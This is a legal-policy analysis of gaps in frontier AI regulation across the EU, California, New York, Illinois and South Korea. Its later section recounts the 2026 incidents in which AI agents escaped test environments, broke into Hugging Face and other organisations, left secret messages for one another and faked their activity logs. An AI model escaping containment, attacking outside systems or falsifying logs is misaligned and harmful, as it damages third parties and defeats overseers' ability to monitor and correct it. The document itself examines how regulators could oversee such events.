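The EU's AI Act leaves national authorities in charge of most "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, so it gives firms some of the same opportunities to choose their regulator. The newest is the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The Act as adopted in 2024 required each member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2026.

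Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage". Member states want to attract AI companies and have a lot of freedom in designing their programmes. If one country's sandbox has a reputation for reading the law generously, developers may apply there. Ahern's concern is based on incentives, since there were hardly any sandboxes to study when she wrote. In mid-2025, Spain had the only one operating under the Act. It received 44 applications and accepted 12 projects, including a tool for checking job applications and a facial recognition system.

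A generous sandbox is worth less to a company than a generous car or device approval, because completing it does not certify that a system complies with the AI Act. The company leaves with a report on what it tested and what it learned. Regulators and notified bodies elsewhere must take that report "positively into account", but they can still reach a different conclusion. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from fines under the Act, but people they harm can still sue them, and data protection law still applies. Ahern thinks some companies may stay away because they would have to show regulators their trade secrets and weaknesses.

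The report could still lead other countries to accept a lenient reading of the law. Suppose officials in one country accept a developer's weak test for racial bias in a hiring tool. An authority in another country would see a favourable official report and might look less closely, especially if it had few AI specialists. The Commission can limit this by setting common rules for all sandboxes, as Ahern urges. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed adding an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, which some developers could use instead of a national one.

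Firms can also sometimes choose who approves their AI systems. If a system is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, the manufacturer picks the notified body that does it. The maker of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, can use a notified body or, if it follows official European technical standards, check its own compliance. For most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, the developer assesses itself, so no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

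Frontier developers cannot choose who regulates their general-purpose models, because the AI Office alone supervises them. But a company that builds a hiring tool on one of those models can still choose which regulatory sandbox to apply to.

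## What today's frontier AI laws cover and what they leave out

Frontier developers cannot choose who regulates their models in the EU, but they can do a lot of work before any regulator has clear authority over it. Frontier AI laws apply only above a certain size or after a certain event, and the size thresholds and triggering events vary by jurisdiction. Following one model through its life shows where the gaps are.

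Suppose a California company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and plans to sell it worldwide. The company and the model meet the size thresholds of every law described here, so whether a law applies at each step depends on whether the event that triggers it has happened.

### Thresholds, dates and penalties

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the statute. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact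 are comparable.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure. Any company that has trained a model with that much compute, or begun to, is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before count as large frontier developers and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from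 large developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended act uses California's thresholds. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, follows the same template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that Illinois requires outside audits, while legislators in California and New York removed that duty before their bills became law. None of the three laws includes a "kill switch" requirement, the duty to be able to shut a model down completely that was among the most controversial parts of an earlier Californian bill.

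South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and prepare to handle safety incidents. The act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

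The US federal government and Britain have no frontier AI statute. Both test models that developers volunteer.

### Training

SB 53 covers the company from the day it begins training. From then on, California can penalise the company for departing from its published safety plan.

The EU's position is less clear. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. This model passes that mark 5% of the way through its training. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

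The EU AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before that point. If a company starts selling a model in Europe in June, the Commission can ask what it did about the risks in January, but if the company scraps the model in May, it may never have owed the Commission anything. This trigger gap means nobody can be sure during training whether the law applies, because that depends on what the company decides later.

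The EU's voluntary code of practice narrows the gap for companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Signatories promise to manage systemic risk during development as well as after release.

### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

Once the model works, the company's engineers start using it, often months before customers can. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers use these models to write code and help design new ones. A model may need access to the company's computers and most sensitive information for this work, so it could do serious damage even if the company never releases it.

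The case against applying the AI Act at this stage starts with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company places a model on the market when it supplies it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. In ordinary language, a company that lets only its own staff use a model has not supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around these market terms. Gori thinks experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release.

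Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, first posted in December 2025, reads the exemptions much more narrowly. The argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network itself, while a system adds the interface, tools and permissions that let it do useful work. A coding agent is a system, for example. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Engineers rarely use a bare model. They use it through a system such as a coding agent.
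2. The Act counts a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use in the Union. Giving a coding agent to staff in Dublin would qualify.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. The exemption in Article 2(8) therefore ends when internal use begins, because it covers only the work done beforehand.

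The Act also covers anyone in the Union who uses an AI system professionally, which could include a foreign developer's European staff. It covers systems outside the Union, too, if their output is used inside it. For example, it could apply if engineers in Paris used research produced by an agent in California.

Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would still cover a weaker, specialised system that a company used in-house but not a far more capable general-purpose one.

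### The exemption for scientific research

Even if Pistillo is right that internal use counts, developers can invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A company might argue that an in-house model that helps design better models qualifies.

Pistillo's answer relies on the words "specifically" and "sole". A model that also drafts legal documents, or that the company later sells, has more than one purpose. Recital 25 supports this reading, because it keeps other AI systems under the Act even if someone uses them for research. It also describes a separate exemption for product-oriented research, which ends when the company puts the resulting system into service or on the market.

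The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from product development by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product development can include trials in a full-scale factory. By analogy, training a small model to be deceptive so that researchers can study deception would count as scientific research, while using a frontier model to make the next training run more efficient would count as product development.

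Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. CERN's collider is enormous and plainly scientific, so scale is a poor guide to whether work counts as scientific research. Purpose is an uncertain guide too, because a discovery made out of curiosity may soon be used in a product. Scientific research is also a broad category under the EU's privacy law, and includes technological development and privately funded work.

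Even so, the narrow reading of Article 2(6) looks strong. EU courts usually interpret exceptions strictly, and a frontier developer would struggle to show that its best general-purpose model had only a scientific purpose.

The argument that internal use puts a model on the market is weaker, because it depends heavily on Recital 97, which also contains language supporting the opposite view. Under the recital, the duties for models should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that answers staff questions about holiday leave would probably be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for the company's commercial products might not be, since the products may depend on it. A court would have to decide where most internal uses fall between these examples.

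The Commission seems ready to test a broad reading. In its first formal requests to leading developers, it asked about security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The summer's escapes from test environments made this question urgent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December, and thinks the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

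If the Commission loses, internal use will be a trigger gap, because the Act's duties would not apply until a model is released, which may never happen. Even if it wins, a territorial gap will remain, because the Act would still not cover a model that stayed outside the Union along with its users and output. A company can therefore lawfully avoid the Act by arranging its business to stay outside it, which is easiest for companies that need little from Europe.

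### What California learns about internal use

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, which avoids the European argument. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety plan how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The duty applies even if the developer never releases the model.

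A quarterly summary can still arrive after a model's release. Suppose a model stays in-house for two months before release, which is about METR's estimate of the internal lead. If that period is equally likely to start at any point in the quarter, there is a one in three chance that the whole two months fall between two summaries.

The state also does less with the summaries than with incident reports. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the office must review critical safety incident reports. The same section requires it to receive the internal-use summaries securely and limit access to them, but not to review them. It also lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

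California therefore has a clear right to information about internal use but little power to act on it. The attorney general can penalise a large developer that breaks its own plan or fails to send a summary. If a developer has followed its plan and reports that a model is dangerous, SB 53 gives the state no power to order the developer to stop using it. The EU has strong powers over models, but whether it can use those powers before a model's release is unsettled.

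SB 53's revenue threshold also creates a trigger gap, like the one the FRONTIER Act's sponsors closed in their draft. A laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue need not send summaries, however powerful its internal models. It must still report critical safety incidents, but that category is meant to cover only rare events.

### Testing before release

The company in the example now tests the model for dangerous abilities. No law in force in California or New York requires it to let outsiders take part in the testing. CSIS notes that the AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations either, though the AI Office can do its own evaluation once it has authority over the model.

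Federal testing of AI models in the United States depends on voluntary agreements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before release. In June 2026 the White House created a broader framework for this kind of access. It considered requiring developers to prove their models safe but kept the framework voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models voluntarily provided by developers, and no statute lets it demand access to a model.

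Under both arrangements, the testers have expertise and often access, but the law does not require them to test every frontier model or allow them to stop a release because of what they find. The federal government can sometimes intervene using other powers, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. But officials can choose whether to use those powers, and do so only after the fact, which falls well short of a duty to supervise.

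If something goes wrong during a test, the developer may have to report it. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this results in death or injury. Tampering with the weights or stealing them counts in the same way.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
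- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Developers usually have 15 days to file a report, but only 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Another trigger gap is that three of the four situations require actual harm, so a near miss often falls outside the law. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but it includes serious property damage and breaches of fundamental rights, so it can cover an event in which nobody is hurt.

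The exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so a company that deliberately tried out its AI in a working hospital could not rely on it. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data about a system's intended use, so an accidental escape from a laboratory fits the definition poorly.

### Release

The laws overlap most once the company sells the model. California requires a public report on the model at or before release, and New York will require much the same from January. Europe's full duties for a systemic-risk model clearly apply at this stage, and South Korea's rules apply once Koreans can use the model.

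Europe's remaining gaps are mostly in the rules for the products that companies build with the model. National authorities used to supervise most AI systems, but the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved some of that work to the EU's AI Office. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

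If a frontier developer makes a hiring tool from its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Dutch start-up makes a hiring tool from the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Dutch authority supervises the tool. National authorities still supervise systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, whoever made the model. The same applies to AI used in products with their own EU safety laws and to some systems for banks, police and border control, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also notes.

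The amended Act sets deadlines that reduce the risk of split supervision leaving gaps in responsibility. American regulators of drug compounding never had such deadlines. If a national authority needs information about a model to finish investigating a high-risk system, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the national authority suspects a violation in a system that only the AI Office may supervise, the Office has four months to say whether it will act and must give reasons if it declines.

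For now, though, regulators have few duties to enforce for many of these systems. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, by 16 months to December 2027. They delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. Until those dates, a dangerous high-risk system may fall into a trigger gap unless other laws already apply to it.

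### Modified models and open weights

Next, another firm retrains the model for its own purposes. Under Commission guidelines, the second firm takes on a model provider's responsibilities only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model in the example, that would be about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of that.

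California also classifies developers by the computing power they have used or intend to use themselves, so a firm that slightly alters someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. The original developer still has its duties, but it may not know about the change or be able to undo it. This gap in responsibility leaves the regulator unsure which company to pursue. There is a good reason for the thresholds, because thousands of businesses adapt models harmlessly and most could not afford a frontier developer's safety programme.

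Publishing a model's weights makes the problem harder because anyone can then copy and alter the model. The AI Act exempts developers of many open models from its documentation rules, but developers of models that pose a systemic risk have the same duties whether the model is open or closed. SB 53 has no exemption for open models.

Enforcement is the weak point. If the Commission ordered the company to withdraw the model, the company could take down its own copy, but people in other countries could keep running theirs. The law still applies to the original release in Europe, but it doesn't cover copies abroad or the people using them there.

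### Military and intelligence use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. South Korea's AI law also excludes AI used only for national defence or security.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company supplies a general-purpose model to an army and also sells it to hospitals and banks, the company keeps its duties for the model, and only the army's own system is exempt. A model made solely for an intelligence agency would very probably fall outside the Act altogether.

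The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Each government has full authority over its own armed forces, but the AI Act does not require it to create an independent body to oversee their use of AI. American states cannot regulate how the Pentagon uses a model, so supervision falls to the federal government, which is also the user. In both cases, no one is responsible for independent supervision unless national law assigns it.

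### The laws side by side

| Law or arrangement | Start | Size threshold | Training and testing | Internal use | Release | Main kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | Covered if the model reaches the EU market; otherwise disputed | Disputed | Covered; Commission can restrict or recall | Trigger |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Safety plan and incident reports | Safety plan and confidential summaries | Public report | Trigger |
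| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | As in California | Close to California's | Close to California's | Public report | Trigger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | As in California | Close to California's, plus audits | Close to California's | Public report | Trigger |
| US federal review | Broader framework June 2026 | None | Voluntary tests | No duty | Voluntary tests | Responsibility |
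| Britain | No frontier law | None | Voluntary tests | No duty | General law only | Responsibility |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Covered if offered in Korea | Probably not covered | Risk management | Trigger |

The entry for internal use in South Korea is based on the act's definition of an AI developer as someone who develops and provides AI. A company that uses its model only internally does not seem to meet that definition.

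### A model that never leaves Texas

A smaller company shows how the thresholds and triggers combine. It has $200 million in annual revenue, and all its staff are in Texas, where it trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It uses the model only in-house, and nothing the model produces goes abroad.

The company could afford the training run, which would cost about $42 million. A good AI chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 21 million chip-hours at $2 each. The model would also be worth regulating, because its training would use slightly more computing power than outsiders estimate the original GPT-4 used, and training methods have improved a great deal since then.

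The laws apply to it as follows:

1. **European Union.** The model has three times the computing power needed for the presumption of systemic risk. But the company has not placed it on the EU market, has no staff using it in the Union and sends no output there. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act does not apply.
2. **California.** The model is at 30% of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the company is not a frontier developer. Its revenue is also well below $500 million, but the law never gets as far as that test.
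3. **New York and Illinois.** The company misses the same thresholds. New York's act also covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.
4. **South Korea.** The model is too small and has no Korean users.
5. **Washington and London.** The company can volunteer for testing, but has no duty to.
6. **Texas.** State law forbids developing AI for certain harmful purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. It does not require a company with lawful aims to test its model or report on it.

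The company has passed one size threshold without triggering any frontier AI law. Ordinary law still applies, so if the model broke into another firm's computers, the victim could sue and prosecutors could investigate. Those remedies mostly come after the harm, and no authority has a duty to examine the model before then.

Small changes would alter the result. If the company opened a Dublin office and its engineers there used the model, the AI Office's authority would depend on how the European dispute over internal use was resolved. If the company sold the model in France, the Act would plainly apply, regardless of revenue.

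If the company used more computing power on the model, California's SB 53 would be the first law to apply. Its threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so the company would become a frontier developer once it used more than another 7 × 10²⁵ operations. It would then have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to submit summaries of internal risk, and SB 53 would not penalize it for failing to report. The summaries and penalties would apply only in the year after its revenue passed $500 million, which might never happen if it didn't sell the model and its other business stayed small.

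The gaps in coverage for this company are mostly trigger gaps. A federal law that applied above 10²⁵ operations from the start of training, regardless of the company's revenue, would close them within the United States. The EU AI Act's lower threshold does not help, because the Act does not apply to a company that stays out of Europe, which is a territorial gap.

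## Who had authority over the AI agents that escaped in summer 2026

The Texas company is hypothetical, but real incidents tested the same laws in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents.

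OpenAI and Anthropic were both within regulators' reach, since they are headquartered in San Francisco, sell in Europe and take in far more than $500 million a year. The incidents therefore mainly tested what has to happen before an authority can act.

### Why California received no incident report

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson told the site that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

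Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury or worse, and the hack injured nobody. The fourth is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the facts with each part of that definition:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable. They were writing in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
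2. **It did so outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.** This was also arguable, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and not to see whether the models would attack a real company.
3. **The way it did so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest part to satisfy, since an incident with limited financial damage is far removed from a catastrophe.

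KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reading of the second part, describing the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

The first part looks stronger now than it did in July. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything but deception. Snow testified before the report appeared, so he may have had less evidence when he answered. The third part could still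 defeat a claim that OpenAI had to report the incident. However, SB 53's catastrophic risks include serious autonomous cyberattacks, and hundreds of agents had just carried out an unplanned attack on a real company.

More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to report only after it has established that a model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe has risen. The state needs the report to find out whether those things are true.

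OpenAI still had to send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from its own use of its models. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mentioned the agents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The same facts in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act did not apply in July because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the result would probably have been the same if it had. Arnold and Llerena find that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the start date of Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, makes no difference either. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois do not help if the developer has nothing it must report. Reporting to a second or third state office adds little protection when the same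 event triggers every report.

Illinois's outside audits could have made more difference. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An auditor under the Illinois law would have a legal basis for investigating. But developers pay their own auditors, so a company might negotiate similar limits.

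### Attorneys general and older laws

State attorneys general could act without a critical safety incident. Every state has a consumer-protection law against deceptive business practices, and these laws apply to AI companies like other businesses.

In early August fifteen states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 2026). They also told it to stop the kind of test that had led to the hack until it could show that it had such tests under control. Their letter could not compel OpenAI to do either, but a subpoena can compel it to hand over records, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced one on 24 August. He is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam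 Altman*, 2026). Marshall may find it hard to connect an unreleased model's attack on another company to a deceived consumer in Alabama. His best argument is probably that OpenAI misled its customers about how safely it works.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His two main claims are that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and that developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards is a public nuisance (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In law, a public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs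 the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

These claims don't have to meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and they offer stronger remedies. Under SB 53, Bonta could seek only fines, but a judge in a nuisance case might come close to ordering OpenAI to stop using a dangerous model.

A lawsuit is slow and its outcome uncertain. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a court must still decide whether a break-in at one company shows a danger to the public. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct, but the suit is limited in that way, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta.

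Bonta also had some influence over OpenAI that he lacked over its rivals. OpenAI began as a charity, so it had to deal with his office when it restructured in 2025. The office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state won concessions on safety. One was an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

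The federal ceiling proposed in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have left the states' general laws in place, so Alabama's investigation would probably have survived it. Bonta's nuisance claim would have been at more risk, because an order changing how OpenAI trains and tests its models would look much like the regulation of development that the draft barred.

### What Washington could do

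Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, told KQED that if a foreign government had broken into Hugging Face, the intrusion would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and led to an indictment or sanctions. But that law mainly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this attack.

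OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after that, when the FBI already knew.

No federal agency had a statutory duty to investigate the safety failure behind the hack. CAISI examines models only by agreement, so it could not demand OpenAI's logs. Members of Congress asked for key records, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

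### The AI Office's requests

The European Commission learned of the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both briefed it by 31 July, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two days after that date. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026).

The companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, Constantin reports. The Office then sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings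 could open that month or be delayed until January, Stanciuc reports.

The Office asked some of the questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to pursue. It didn't first have to prove that anyone had suffered a particular level of harm, but it may have to prove that the AI Act applied to the tests.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The companies' first argument is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that is little help to the Commission because nobody planned these attacks. OpenAI also did not supply the unreleased model to anyone when its agents escaped, so it is hard to argue that the escape itself put the model on the market.

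The opposing argument is that the exemption makes sense only while a test stays contained. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including these tests, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption turns out to cover escapes.

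In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit the incident report that the Act required. If the Act required that report, the exemption cannot cover everything that goes wrong in testing.

The Commission may have a narrower and safer argument about Hugging Face. OpenAI called only one of the two models "pre-release". If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had continuing duties to assess and reduce its risks, and the exemption would help the company much less. The Commission could then examine how OpenAI tested that model without deciding whether an escape counts as a release. The unreleased model would still be difficult, unless OpenAI later sold it in the EU. OpenAI might also dispute whether the Commission can fine it for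 events before 2 August, when the Commission's powers began.

Remedies are also in dispute. The AI Office can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Dublin, told MLex that it cannot restrict models and that fines are the limit of its power. Withdrawal achieves little, however, if the dangerous model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem, which would suit an internal test much better.

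Victims could also seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Gori pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He questions whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

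### Mostly a trigger gap

The incidents mainly exposed a gap in what triggers oversight. California's SB 53 was written for frontier developers, and the state had jurisdiction over both companies, but its emergency office's role began only with an injury or a narrowly defined kind of deception. In Europe, it is unclear whether the law applies before a sale. Giving SB 53's powers to the federal government, or having another state adopt the same definition, would not have helped.

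There was also a gap in responsibility, because dozens of attorneys general could have investigated but none had to, and the federal government had not assigned the job to anyone. The gap mattered less than it did with NECC, the compounding pharmacy, because the hack was so prominent that several officials wanted the case. If the escape had been less embarrassing, they might not have pursued it.

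Most of the facts came from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI admitted its part five days later, and METR and Redwood added details that no state law would have produced. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. But companies chose what to disclose and when. KQED warned in July that Meta and Google DeepMind might have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and both Meta and Google have since reported some. Mission Local reports that another OpenAI incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, became public only through Reuters.

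The attorneys general made up for a different weakness, because they could compel OpenAI to produce records it had not volunteered, but only after the hack was public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or fixed it quietly, Marshall and Bonta would have had no reason to send a subpoena.

### OpenAI's request and the suspicion about it

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity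 requirements throughout development.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so the deadline never starts for a company that does not notice its agents attacking someone. Adding monitoring to the reporting duty would address this weakness.

OpenAI's definition is narrow, though it would cover the Hugging Face hack. The day before it disclosed that hack, OpenAI described another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If that model did not breach anyone else's security, the proposed rule would probably not cover its escape.

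OpenAI is suspected of wanting rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the extra staff and monitoring technology could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it made a similar argument against state rules, telling Governor Gavin Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI.

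How much the rule would protect OpenAI depends on the size threshold. Very few start-ups train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those that do have usually raised a great deal of money. A monitoring duty that applied only above that line would burden a few well-funded rivals but not most small companies. A lower threshold would strengthen Kimura's objection. Exempting small firms from expensive paperwork would be reasonable, but an agent that can break into another company is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

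Critics have other reasons for doubt. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's first frontier safety bill, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It also made the new request in the final days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI who has tracked OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, nevertheless welcomed the proposal because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

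### Other proposed repairs

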